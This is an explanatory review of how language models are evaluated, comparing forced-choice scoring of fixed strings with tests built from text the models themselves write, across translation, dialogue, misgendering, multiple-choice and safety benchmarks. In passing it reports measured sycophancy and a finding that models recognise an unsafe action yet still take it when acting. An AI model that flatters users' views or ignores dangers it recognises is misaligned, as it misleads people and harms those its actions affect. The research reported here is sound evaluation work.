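Vamvas and Sennrich argue that distilled models are affected most because they learned only from another model's translations, which are less varied and less noisy than human ones. A distilled model can therefore become very good at producing one conventional translation without learning to rank unusual but correct sentences. This explanation is plausible, but the distilled models were also much smaller, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of size and training text.

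### What the checking leaves out

The checking process could also have raised the scores by removing difficult items. Vamvas and Sennrich describe one item they dropped, based on the question "Why did Judah lose its land and temple?" The human translator wrote "sein Land mitsamt dem Tempel" ("its land along with the temple"), using the somewhat formal preposition "mitsamt". The distilled model slightly preferred a version with the incorrect genitive, scoring it −2.55 against −2.58 for the correct one. But when the commercial system and the distilled model translated the question themselves, both used "und" ("and"), which avoids the preposition.

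They also acknowledge that the new tests may leave out rare and difficult cases, because machine translations may use a construction only where it is straightforward. They consider this bias desirable because they want to predict what the system will write. For example, if the system would always write "und" instead of "mitsamt", its preference after "mitsamt" doesn't affect its translations.

In the released DistilLingEval test sets, the genitive test shrank from 3,404 items to 635, so some of its increase from 91.2% to 99.6% may come from this selection removing difficult items. The "Ding" test stayed almost the same size (18,647 items before and 18,659 after), so dropped items can't explain its increase from 94.7% to 98.7%, although the remaining sentences may have become easier.

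It is harder to tell whether the new scores are right about the plausible errors. Vamvas and Sennrich knew from real translations that the implausible errors hardly ever occur, so they could recognise a false positive. They could not check each missing "un-" this way. The 93.9% is probably a better forecast than the 78.3% because it comes from more typical sentences, but confirming this would require counting the errors in the models' own translations.

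Vamvas and Sennrich regard human-written pairs as a test of robustness, meaning how well a model handles text to which it assigns low probability, and don't recommend abandoning them. Robustness matters when a person supplies part of the translation or requires a particular technical term. The system may well then have to continue from "Gremium", and a model that favours "Ding" after it has a real weakness.

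### Failures that fixed pairs hide

Fixed pairs can also make a translation system look better than it is. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) gives an example with pronouns. In "The prototype has passed every test, sir. It's working", the German word for "it" must be "er", because "Prototyp" is masculine. Other nouns require "sie" or "es". ContraPro, a standard test, pairs each of 12,000 translations with two versions that contain the wrong pronoun.

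Two translation systems did about equally well on ContraPro, scoring 76.5% and 77.9%. The researchers then had each system translate the English and checked whether the result contained the right pronoun and neither of the wrong ones. When the noun was in an earlier sentence, the scores were 47.8% and 70.5%. The weaker system wrote "es" far too often. It was right 94.3% of the time when "es" was correct but only 20.7% when "er" was.

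The ContraPro scores cover all the sentences, so the two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable. In a cleaner comparison, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt made each system begin with the human translation, up to the word before the pronoun, and then continue by itself. The systems then scored 72.2% and 71.1%, so the difference between them nearly disappeared. The weaker system could choose the right pronoun after a human-written beginning but often failed to produce it in its own translation.

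The check on the translations has faults too. It penalises a correct translation that avoids the pronoun, and it can accept a pronoun that refers to something else. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt therefore disregard small differences, but these faults alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

*Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) also cautions that accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't necessarily reflect how well a large language model generates translations. Researchers still build such pairs. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), for example, turns a dataset designed for checking generated translations into a forced-choice test by swapping one word in the reference translation.

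### From translations to replies

The same question arises with chatbots, which developers often train on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a trained model gives the preferred reply a higher probability. Most of the models tested did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known open models scored 40% to 42% with summed log-probability and 53% to 54% with length-normalised log-probability. Preferred replies are usually longer, which lowers their summed scores.

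These models were popular because people liked what they wrote, so a low score on fixed replies clearly didn't mean that their own replies were bad. To examine the relationship more closely, Chen and colleagues followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through training. At intervals, they measured its accuracy on the fixed pairs and its win rate, which is how often a judge, in this case GPT-4, prefers the model's own replies to another model's.

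Early in training, accuracy on the fixed pairs and the win rate of the model's own replies rose together. Later, once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that training too hard on the difference between two given replies damages the model's general ability to write.

These pairs are not minimal pairs, since the two replies can differ in length, content and tone at once. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tests that vary only one thing, such as whether a reply takes up the main point of a remark. But in both kinds of test, the model may assign both replies a low probability. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) criticises this kind of accuracy for ignoring how likely the model is to produce either reply.

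The most direct remedy is to let the model write and examine the result, as Schuster and Linzen did with their sentences about things that don't exist, but someone then has to decide what each sentence means. Vamvas and Sennrich kept the automatic scoring of a forced-choice test and changed only the source of the strings, using machine-written text. This was fairly easy in translation, because the English sentence fixes the meaning and different systems often choose the same words for it. In dialogue, two chatbots told about a sister's new bakery may give entirely different replies. Vamvas and Sennrich expected dialogue to need more elaborate ways of obtaining suitable text, and suggested translating existing replies into another language and back.

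## How does a test built from the model's own responses work?

Kim and Misra build their dialogue test from replies generated by the model they are testing. They call the method Divide, Generate, Recombine, and Compare (DGRC), after its four steps.

They object to fixed responses for two reasons. First, a single wording has to stand for every reply to the main point. Second, even a longer hand-written list would reflect the researcher's own idea of a good reply and might contain nothing the model would write, a concern they take from Schuster and Linzen.

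### Splitting a sentence and putting it back together

Kim and Misra explain the method with the sentence "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" The main point is that the librarian is famous, and the pasta is a side remark. The steps are:

1. Divide the sentence into two shorter ones, "The librarian likes pasta!" and "The librarian is famous!"
2. Give the model each short sentence separately and have it generate several replies.
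3. Put the original sentence back together.
4. Compute the probability of each reply after the original sentence, and compare every reply about fame with every reply about pasta.

With this division, nobody has to read the replies to decide what they are about. The method counts any reply the model wrote after "The librarian likes pasta!" as a reply to the side remark.

The score is the share of comparisons that the main point wins:

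Preference = (1 / n²) × Σ 1[s(rᵢ | U) > s(qⱼ | U)], summed over every i and j from 1 to n

s(x | U) = log P(x | U) / |x|

Here U is the original sentence, r₁ to rₙ are the replies to the main clause, and q₁ to qₙ are the replies to the side remark. 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The score s is the reply's log-probability per token, where |x| is the number of tokens in the reply. Kim and Misra's preprint omits the division by length from the formula. The published version includes it but has the same regression results, so the change probably corrects the description rather than the analysis.

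The table shows a small example with three replies on each side. The replies and their scores are invented. Each cell gives the clause whose reply has the higher score.

| | "Me too!" (−1.4) | "What's her favourite kind?" (−1.9) | "You should cook for her." (−2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wow, famous for what?" (−1.2) | Fame | Fame | Fame |
| "I had no idea!" (−1.6) | Pasta | Fame | Fame |
| "Has she written a book?" (−2.3) | Pasta | Pasta | Fame |

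The replies about fame win six of the nine comparisons, so the model's preference for the main point is 67%. A forced-choice test would use only one of these comparisons. If the researcher had happened to write "Has she written a book?" and "Me too!", the model would have failed the item.

### Ten models and 300 sentences

Kim and Misra used the 300 sentences that Kim and colleagues wrote for their 2022 test of short replies like "No, he did not". They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and of Qwen2.5 in four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion. All ten models are small by current standards.

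The instruction-tuned models received the sentence as a user's message in their usual chat format, with an instruction to reply naturally in one short sentence, as if in conversation. Base models have no chat format, so they continued a line of narrative in which Marco says the sentence and Ellie replies. Kim and Misra drew the names at random from a list of 400.

To get varied replies, the researchers combined several decoding settings. They set the temperature to 0.7 or 1 and top-p to 0, 0.9 or 0.95, and they either limited the choice to the 50 most probable tokens or set no such limit. A top-p of 0 presumably leaves only the most probable token, which amounts to greedy decoding. For each clause, they kept the model's ten replies with the highest log-probabilities, which gives 100 comparisons per item.

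Kim and Misra checked for a preference for the last clause with the same kind of control as the 2022 study, repeating the test with "The librarian likes pasta and is famous". They also swapped the clauses, as in "The librarian, who is famous, likes pasta", to check that the results didn't depend on which fact came first.

### Does the main point win?

On average, the ten models preferred replies to the second clause more strongly when the first clause was a side remark than when "and" joined the two. Instruction-tuned models showed a larger difference than base models. Kim and Misra found no notable effect of model size. Swapping the clauses changed the preference by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

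In a regression that allows for differences between sentences and between models, the intercept was 0.56. The estimated effects were 0.14 for sentence structure, 0.01 for instruction tuning, and 0.11 for the interaction between them.

The intercept of a regression is often the score in one reference condition, such as base models on sentences with "and". In that case, instruction-tuned models would score 0.56 + 0.01 + 0.14 + 0.11, or 82%, on sentences with a side remark. But the paper's plot of these estimates has a scale that runs only from 40% to 70%. The numbers do fit the plot if 0.56 is the average over all conditions and each effect is split evenly around it. The structure effect then puts sentences with a side remark 7 points above the average, at 63%, and sentences with "and" 7 points below it, at 49%. The same calculation gives these figures for the two kinds of model:

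| | Side remark ("who likes pasta") | Joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 60% | 51% |
| Instruction-tuned models | 66% | 47% |

The gap between the two structures was about 9 points for base models and about 20 for instruction-tuned ones. Part of this increase came from the control sentences, where instruction-tuned models were slightly less likely to prefer the second clause. Instruction tuning raised the preference for the main point by only 6 or 7 points on the sentences with a side remark.

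Kim and Misra suggest that instruction tuning makes models more sensitive to the main point of a remark. The result is consistent with this, but the instruction-tuned models also had a different prompt, which asked them to reply naturally and could account for some of the difference. The regression also assumes that instruction tuning has the same effect on every model, and the ten models form only five pairs from two families, so its very small p-values are much better evidence about these models than about others.

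### "Hey, wait a minute"

The second experiment tested whether models are more likely to address a side remark when the reply begins with "Hey, wait a minute!" than when it begins with "No, that's not true!" Kim and Misra included the second opening in the generation step so that the model would contradict the preceding clause. They expected "Hey, wait a minute!" to weaken the models' preference for the main point, but only in sentences with a side remark.

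The regression shows that the opening did matter more in those sentences. The interaction between opening and structure was 0.06, with a p-value below 0.001. Calculated as before, the coefficients give these averages:

| | Side remark | Joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|
| One opening | 61% | 47% |
| The other opening | 56% | 48% |

It is unclear which opening belongs in which row. Kim and Misra write that "Hey, wait a minute!" reduced the preference for the main point, which would put it in the second row. But in their appendix they describe the variable as 1 for "Hey, wait a minute!" and 0 for "No, that's not true!". With that coding, the positive coefficients mean that "Hey, wait a minute!" *increased* the preference for the main point, from 56% to 61%.

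In both the preprint and the published version, the table as described contradicts the paper's main claim about this experiment. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the description of the coding, because the abstract, the results section and the appendix's account of the plot all report a reduction. The paper also has smaller mismatches between text and tables. For example, the p-value for swapping the clauses is 0.42 in the text and 0.46 in the table. The safe conclusion is that the opening shifted the preference by about 5 points in sentences with a side remark and hardly at all in sentences with "and".

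Even if the reduction is real, it is probably smaller than it would be in people. Syrett and Koev didn't test this directly, but two of their results together allow a rough estimate:

- Students chose "Hey, wait a minute" over "That's not true" for 54.4% of objections to the main clause and 77% of objections to a side remark. Switching from "That's not true" to "Hey, wait a minute" therefore multiplies the odds that the objection concerns the main clause by (54.4 / 77) ÷ (45.6 / 23), which is about 0.36.
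- When the objection began with "No", other students chose the main clause 73.9% of the time, which is odds of about 2.8 to 1.
- Multiplying 2.8 by 0.36 gives odds of about 1 to 1.

By this estimate, "Hey, wait a minute" would lower people's preference for the main clause from about 74% to about 50%. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that "No" and "That's not true" work the same way and that the two groups of students were alike. It suggests that a model could match people's behavior without preferring the side remark after "Hey, wait a minute."

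Instruction tuning gave no particular advantage. On sentences with a side remark, instruction-tuned models scored only about one point higher than base models, based on the coefficients.

### A shorter kind of side remark

Kim and Misra repeated both experiments with nominal appositives, which are side remarks without a verb, such as "a retired badminton player" in "The painter, a retired badminton player, volunteers regularly at a local church." In the generation step, they added the missing verb, so the model replied to "The painter is a retired badminton player."

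The models again preferred replies to the main clause when the sentence had a side remark, and again showed no such preference when "and" joined the two facts. But the pattern from the second experiment disappeared. Results for the two structures now looked alike, with preferences for the second clause at or above 50%.

Kim and Misra suggest that a nominal appositive may be less clearly a side remark than a relative clause. Syrett and Koev's results from students give this explanation little support. When the side remark was in the middle of the sentence, the students aimed the objection at the main clause about as often for nominal appositives (81.6%) as for relative clauses (78.9%). It is also possible that the effect of "Hey, wait a minute!" was never very robust.

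### Replies to half a sentence

No published study appears to have used or criticised DGRC since the preprint came out in October 2025. The limitations Kim and Misra discuss mostly concern the range of sentences and the effects of instruction tuning. The weaknesses below follow from how the method works, and nobody has measured how much they affect the results.

The model writes each reply to only half of the sentence, and it might respond quite differently to the whole. After "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!", a natural question is "Is she famous for her pasta?" The method would be unlikely to produce this reply, because neither half mentions both facts. Splitting the sentence also turns the side remark into an announcement. A model given only "The librarian likes pasta!" has nothing else to respond to, so it may write an enthusiastic reply that it would not give to a passing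 mention of pasta.

A researcher could check for this with the measure of distributional discrepancy from translation. The model would also reply to the whole sentence, and the researcher would compare the scores of those replies with those of the 20 replies in the test. If the replies to the whole sentence scored much higher, the test would again be comparing strings that the model was unlikely to write.

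The method also assumes that a reply to one clause still addresses that clause when it follows the full sentence. This can fail with "Me too!" After "The librarian likes pasta!", it means that the speaker likes pasta too, but after the full sentence it would more naturally mean that the speaker is also famous. The method still counts it as a reply about pasta. In the invented example, "Me too!" accounted for two of the three wins for pasta, and without it the preference for the main point would rise from 67% to 83%.

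Other replies, such as "I had no idea!", fit either clause. If three of the ten replies on each side were like this, only 49 (7 × 7) of the 100 comparisons would be between replies that clearly address different clauses. The rest would add noise and could make a model look less sensitive to the main point than it is.

A related study shows how a researcher could check what generated text means. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) studied why people choose one wording over another. They took 309 utterances from recorded conversations and cut each one after its main verb. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote paraphrases of what the speaker had said next and free continuations with any plausible meaning.

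The researchers also used a language model to judge whether each continuation was a paraphrase. They discarded failed paraphrases and counted any free continuation that matched the speaker's meaning as a paraphrase. When they checked 400 of the judgments by hand, 98.75% were correct. The generated text differed slightly in length from what people had said, so they selected about half of it with a matching range of lengths.

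The speaker's own wording was the most probable option in 53.4% of the paraphrase sets, compared with 16.5% expected by chance. In the sets of free continuations, it was the most probable option in 15.2%, compared with 7.2% expected by chance. Probability therefore predicted what people said better when the alternatives all had the same meaning. Utting and colleagues used GPT-2 to score text that GPT-4o had written, so their study doesn't show what either model would say in its own replies.

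DGRC reports no such check on meaning. A judge could label each reply as about fame, pasta, both or neither, and the researcher could drop the unclear replies. The judge would have to see the whole sentence, since a judge who saw only "The librarian likes pasta!" would make the same mistake about "Me too!"

### Comparing ten strings instead of one

Kim and Misra's selection method could worsen the problem of vague replies. They keep the ten replies with the highest log-probabilities. If these are summed over tokens, the method favours short replies. Stock phrases such as "That's great!" are short and common, so they could easily fill several of the ten places. The last step uses log-probability per token, which often favours longer strings, so the short replies kept earlier could then be at a disadvantage.

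If the same phrase appears on both sides, both copies have the same score after the full sentence, and the formula counts the tie as a loss for the main point. Suppose a model gave the same ten replies to both short sentences, and each of the ten had a different score. Of the 100 comparisons, 10 would be ties, and each side would win 45. The formula would give a preference of 45%, although the model's replies show no preference. Counting each tie as half a win would correct this to 50%.

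The larger problem is that the method still compares individual strings. Suppose a model responds to the librarian's fame 90% of the time, using 1,000 replies with a probability of 0.0009 each. It responds to the pasta only 10% of the time, but ten of those replies have a probability of 0.005 each. If all the replies have the same number of tokens, each of those ten scores higher than every reply about fame. DGRC would then report a 0% preference for the main point. Adding up the ten probabilities on each side would still favour pasta, by 0.05 to 0.009.

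DGRC largely avoids one problem with fixed responses, that the researcher's taste in wording may decide the result, because the model writes the replies and the same procedure selects them for both clauses. The researcher still chooses the sentences, the prompt and the decoding settings.

A test built from the model's own responses only reduces the problem of letting one wording represent a whole meaning, since ten replies are still a small part of what a model could say. It also gives every reply equal weight, so the tenth most probable counts as much as the first. And it only partly ensures that the test uses text the model would write, because the model wrote the replies in response to a different sentence.

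The control sentences remove some of these weaknesses. "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous" and "The librarian likes pasta and is famous" split into the same two short sentences, so the same replies can be used to test both. If the replies about pasta are shorter or more common than those about fame, they have that advantage in both versions. Any difference in score must then come from how the two versions present the facts. The 14-point difference between the structures is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to the main point than the 63% average for sentences with a side remark.

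The difference doesn't measure how strong that sensitivity is, because the score counts only wins and losses, as in the example of "did" and "has". Kim and Misra also note that a conversation may be more likely to continue from the last part of a sentence, even when "and" joins two equal facts. If so, the control sentences contain a little of the effect they are meant to exclude, and the true difference is larger than 14 points.

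## What do generated responses reveal, and what do they miss?

DGRC has the model write replies, but it still compares their probabilities. A more direct approach is to count how often a behaviour appears in the text a model writes. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian and colleagues (2025) compared such counts with forced-choice tests of misgendering (referring to someone with the wrong pronouns or other wrongly gendered words). They tested six base models from the Llama, Mixtral and OLMo families on both versions of three datasets, and the two versions gave conflicting results on 20.2% of instances.

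### From template to text and back

Two of the datasets, MISGENDERED and RUFF, consist of hand-written templates with a gap for a pronoun. Here is an invented item on the MISGENDERED pattern:

- Robin's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs. Robin has sore eyes, so please read the letter to ___.

"Xe" is a neopronoun, a recently coined gender-neutral pronoun. In the forced-choice version, the researchers fill the gap with "him", "her", "them" and "xem" in turn. The model passes if the string with "xem" has the lowest perplexity, or equivalently the highest length-normalised log-probability.

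Subramonian and colleagues turned each template into a generation test in two ways. In one, they cut the item just before the gap, so the model continues from "please read the letter to". In the other, they filled the gap with "xem", and the model continues after the full sentence. The model generates five continuations of 50 tokens for each prompt. A continuation passes if its first pronoun belongs to the right set or if it contains no pronoun at all.

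The third dataset, TANGO, works in the opposite direction, because it supplies only an opening for the model to continue. Say the opening is "Alex is a pilot who loves their job" and the model writes "He flies to Rome every week" (both invented). The model has failed the generation test. To make a forced-choice test, the researchers rewrite the model's own sentence once for each pronoun:

- He flies to Rome every week.
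- She flies to Rome every week.
- They fly to Rome every week.
- Xe flies to Rome every week.

The model passes this test if the "they" version has the lowest perplexity, so it can pass here even though it wrote "he". A mostly rule-based program rewrites the text and adjusts the verbs. It can miss the second of two joined verbs and produce something like "He cries and hug Sarah", which would raise the perplexity of the "he" version because of the verb error rather than the pronoun.

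### Where the two versions agree

Some disagreement is unavoidable. Imagine that after "please read the letter to", a model gives "xem" a probability of 0.30, "them" 0.10, "her" 0.06 and "him" 0.04. If the rest of the sentence makes no difference, the forced-choice test picks "xem" every time. A model that samples its next word will choose "xem" in only 60% of the cases where it writes one of these four. Subramonian and colleagues derive the general formula:

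Chance of disagreement = 1 − P(favoured pronoun) / (sum of P over all the pronouns)

The formula assumes plain sampling, with a pronoun as the next word. The forced-choice test also scores the words after the gap, so another pronoun may score higher if those words are improbable after "xem".

The researchers compared the two versions over a whole dataset using the Matthews correlation. It is 1 if both versions always give the same pass-or-fail result, 0 if their results are unrelated, and −1 if their results are always opposite. The table gives the range of correlations across models and pronouns. For MISGENDERED and RUFF, it uses the continuations that start just before the gap.

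| Dataset | Text in the forced-choice test | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | Hand-written templates | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| RUFF | Hand-written templates | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| TANGO | The model's own continuations | 0.40 to 0.76 |

Subramonian and colleagues conclude that the models would be unlikely to write the MISGENDERED and RUFF templates, which threatens the validity of those tests. This fits the translation results, where pairs with a high distributional discrepancy produced false alarms. This is a good reason to prefer sampled material when the aim is to predict a model's output.

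The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text's source, though, because TANGO has different openings from the other two datasets, and nobody built a second forced-choice test from the models' continuations of MISGENDERED items. The researchers also had to discard TANGO continuations without a pronoun, since there was nothing to rewrite. In the other datasets, such continuations counted as passes, which could conflict with a failure on the template.

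TANGO's forced-choice test also favours whichever pronoun the model has just written, so some agreement between the test and the generated text is built in. The rewriting program changes pronouns but leaves other gendered words alone. If a model writes "She is a talented actress", the "he" version becomes "He is a talented actress", which is less probable partly because the model wrote "actress" to match "she".

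Imbalanced scores make the low correlations harder to interpret too. Two unrelated tests that each pass 95% of items will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²), so high raw agreement is weak evidence that two tests are related. But the correlation can be low even when the failures overlap as much as possible. Suppose that out of 1,000 items, a model fails 10 on the forced-choice test and 200 on the generation test. If all 10 failures are among the 200, the correlation is still only about 0.20. Subramonian and colleagues attribute the near-zero values on MISGENDERED to this kind of imbalance. The correlations also use only the first of the five continuations for each item, so random variation in sampling lowers them further.

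A more direct check is to score the fixed replies alongside sampled ones. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) did this for 104 scenarios and eight models, ranking five fixed replies to each scenario together with ten that the model wrote. Overall, the fixed replies fell well within the range of the sampled ones. That makes it reasonable to compare the fixed replies with each other but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show how often a model would write them.

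### What the annotators found

Two of the researchers read 2,400 of the continuations from MISGENDERED and RUFF. They marked each one as correct, as misgendering, or as having no pronoun for the person in question. On 200 continuations that both of them marked, they agreed 96% of the time. For many models, the automatic rule agreed with the human labels less often than that. These three cases show why:

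| What the model wrote | Automatic rule | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Him" for someone who uses he/him, then a claim that his pronouns are they/them | Correct | Misgendering |
| "Her" for a second person whom the model had introduced | Misgendering | No misgendering |
| "Them" for things that people write down | Misgendering | No misgendering |

The rule misses the first case because it stops at the first pronoun. In the second and third, it finds a pronoun but can't identify what the pronoun refers to. Even when the two standards agree, the result may not show that a model can use the right pronoun. One model continued with only a list of numbers, which contains no misgendering by either standard.

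The annotators also found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or occupation, which a choice between four pronouns could not reveal. The larger Llama model did this especially often with "xe" when it continued from just before the gap, although it used the other pronouns correctly. Under the automatic rule, a model that uses "xe" correctly in 95 of 100 continuations and errs in five gets the same score as one that repeats the name in 95 and errs in five. Someone who uses "xe" might reasonably think the first model treats them better.

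Some models added unnecessary gendered words. One stated that Elizabeth, whose pronouns were he/him, "is a girl". This happened more often with MISGENDERED, which refers to people by name, than with RUFF, which refers to them by occupation. The annotators recorded these words separately because whether they count as misgendering can depend on the person and the situation.

Open text requires a classifier, which can be any rule, program or person that categorises each response. The classifier's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. If 10 of 1,000 replies misgender someone, a classifier that catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag about 9 real cases and 20 false ones. The apparent rate is then almost 3% instead of 1%, and about two thirds of the flagged replies misgender no one.

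If the researcher knows both error rates, the true rate can be recovered:

True rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that gives the correct figure of 1%. But if the researcher had estimated the false-alarm rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the result would drop to about 0.4%. A few hundred hand-labelled replies may not be enough to tell 2% from 2.5%.

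### The first letter and the written answer

A model's forced-choice answer can also differ from what it writes. Researchers often give a model a question with lettered options and treat the letter most likely to be the first token of its reply as its answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this letter with the full written answer for six instruction-tuned models. They used 414 survey questions on public issues and shuffled the options ten times.

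For the Llama 2 chat models, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the answer in the generated text on 66.2% of the questions at 7 billion parameters and on 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals were one important reason. A model may start with "I don't have personal opinions" and never pick an option, even though "B" has a higher probability than "A" or "C" as the first token. Many mismatches did not involve refusals, and some of those replies opened with a word like "Sure".

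The letters were also easier to influence than the written answers. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt had no sample and instead told the model to begin with a single letter. The model's written answers after the sample question were spread much more evenly. A companion paper, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were generally more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a model whose first letters already matched its text.

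On the MMLU exam questions, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when judged by its written answers and 34.9% when judged by first letters. Using written answers could also lower a score. The same model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject completely when judged by its written answers.

Identifying the chosen option from the text again required a classifier. Searching for a letter followed by a full stop found the right option only 55% of the time. A language model trained on 1,000 labelled answers was 99% accurate, and one trained on 80 was 96% accurate. The conclusion that first letters misrepresent the text therefore depends on a good classifier. Wang and colleagues compared the text only with first tokens, so their mismatch rates don't apply to tests that score whole strings.

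Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) later found a partial remedy, described in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They point out that even a valid letter can be misleading, because a reply that begins with "A" may turn out to be "A possible answer could be C". They therefore put a fixed opening, such as "The correct option is:", at the start of the model's reply and scored the next token.

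The opening raised average accuracy on 14 benchmarks for all eight models tested, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, went from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU, so its original low score had little to do with a lack of knowledge. But the opening lowered an earlier Gemma model's accuracy on a test of moral decisions from 77.5% to 64.3%.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a first-token score can fail badly without any visible sign. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked a small Qwen3 model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable first token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers typically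 had a total probability of around one in a quadrillion.

The scoring program rescaled the tiny probabilities of the five permitted answers to add up to 1 and returned an ordinary-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts of whether a reader was right had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. After the researchers added a fixed opening to the reply, the AUC rose to 0.62. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring the total probability of the permitted answers and reading what the model writes without restrictions.

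They also found a case where the text was less informative than the probabilities. When they took the forecast from the model's unrestricted reply, the AUC was on average 0.08 lower across four models than with the fixed opening. One model wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages. The probabilities show whether a model was close to writing 50 or 90 instead, which a single written number hides.

### Safety questions in two formats

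Recent safety evaluations show how much the format can affect a result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models from early 2026 the same 220 questions with and without answer options. The models wrote their answers in both cases, so the comparison tests the effect of offering a closed set of options, not the effect of scoring answers by string probability.

| Questions | With options | Without options |
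|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting agreement with the user's views) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On the sycophancy questions, the format even changed which model scored highest. With options it was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 57.1%, and without them it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 75.0%. One possible explanation is that the options show the model a sycophantic answer it might not have written on its own. On MMLU, by contrast, the options help, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one.

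A program also scored the multiple-choice answers by reading off the chosen option, while a language model judged the open answers. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole procedure and doesn't treat either set of scores as a measure of the models' true safety.

In another part of the study, Gringras scored refusals with both a keyword search and a language-model judge, and the two agreed only moderately. Relying on keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one of them, a 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek V3.2 with keyword scoring became a 3.6-point rise with the judge.

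*SameFact* (2026) applies the idea of a minimal pair to situations instead of strings. The two versions in each of its 300 pairs describe the same task and proposed action, but differ in one fact that makes the action safe in one version and unsafe in the other. Six models judged whether the action was safe, decided whether to let it go ahead, or freely chose what to do first. In all six models, the fact influenced the free choice less overall than it influenced the judgment.

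The size of this influence varied with the model and the kind of fact. Across 24 such combinations, the ranking from safety judgments correlated at 0.817 with the ranking from decisions to let the action go ahead, but at only 0.470 with the ranking from free choices. A model may therefore recognise a danger when asked about it and still ignore it when acting, so finding out what an agent will do requires letting it act.

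Open answers aren't necessarily closer to a stable underlying preference. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models for the highest tax they would accept in nine scenarios, then in a later round had them vote yes or no on a proposed tax in the same scenarios. Claude Haiku's typical maximum was between $575 and $1,650 a year, depending on the scenario. Yet it voted yes at $3,000 every time, even though the vote assumed a lower income. Its open answers were also inconsistent with each other, since they were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a maximum.

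### How many samples are enough?

A forced-choice test gives the same score every time, but a count from sampled text varies by chance. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of n independent responses, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Halving the standard error of an estimated rate takes four times as many samples. With 20 cases in 100 responses, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval runs from 12% to 28%. With 200 cases in 1,000 responses, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the interval narrows to 17.5% to 22.5%.

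The formula breaks down when the behaviour never appears, because p = 0 gives a standard error of 0, as if the researcher were certain. The useful question is how common the behaviour could be without showing up. If its true rate is p, the chance of n independent responses without a single case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)ⁿ is close to −np, and that of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

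| Responses without a single case | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The misgendering study generates five continuations per item. The shortcut is too crude for a sample this small. Even if none of the five misgenders the person, the exact 95% upper bound on the model's misgendering rate for that item is 45%. A model that misgenders the person 20% of the time would still produce five clean continuations about a third of the time. The study can estimate averages across hundreds of items, but it gives very little information about how reliable a model is on any single one.

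A thousand clean responses are much better evidence, but they don't rule out a problem with a rate of 0.3%, which would produce 3,000 cases in a million conversations. A researcher needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a problem that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

Cases the classifier misses weaken the bound further. If it detects only half of the real cases, the upper bound after a thousand unflagged responses is 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

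Repeated samples from one prompt also provide less information than the same number of samples from different prompts. TANGO has 480 openings for each pronoun, so five continuations of each make 2,400 responses per pronoun. These responses are not independent if a model tends to get all five continuations of an opening right or all five wrong. If the correlation between continuations of the same opening is 0.5, the average of the 2,400 responses is about as precise as the average of 800 independent responses (2,400 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

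### A rate for one setting

All these figures apply only to the decoding settings the researcher used. For example, whether a reply is harmful might depend on a single token, with a probability of 0.998 for a harmless word and 0.002 for a harmful one. At a temperature of 1, a thousand samples would have about an 86% chance of including the harmful word at least once. At a temperature of 0.5, the harmful word's probability falls to about 1 in 250,000, and a thousand samples would almost certainly not include it. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling at 0.95 would never produce it.

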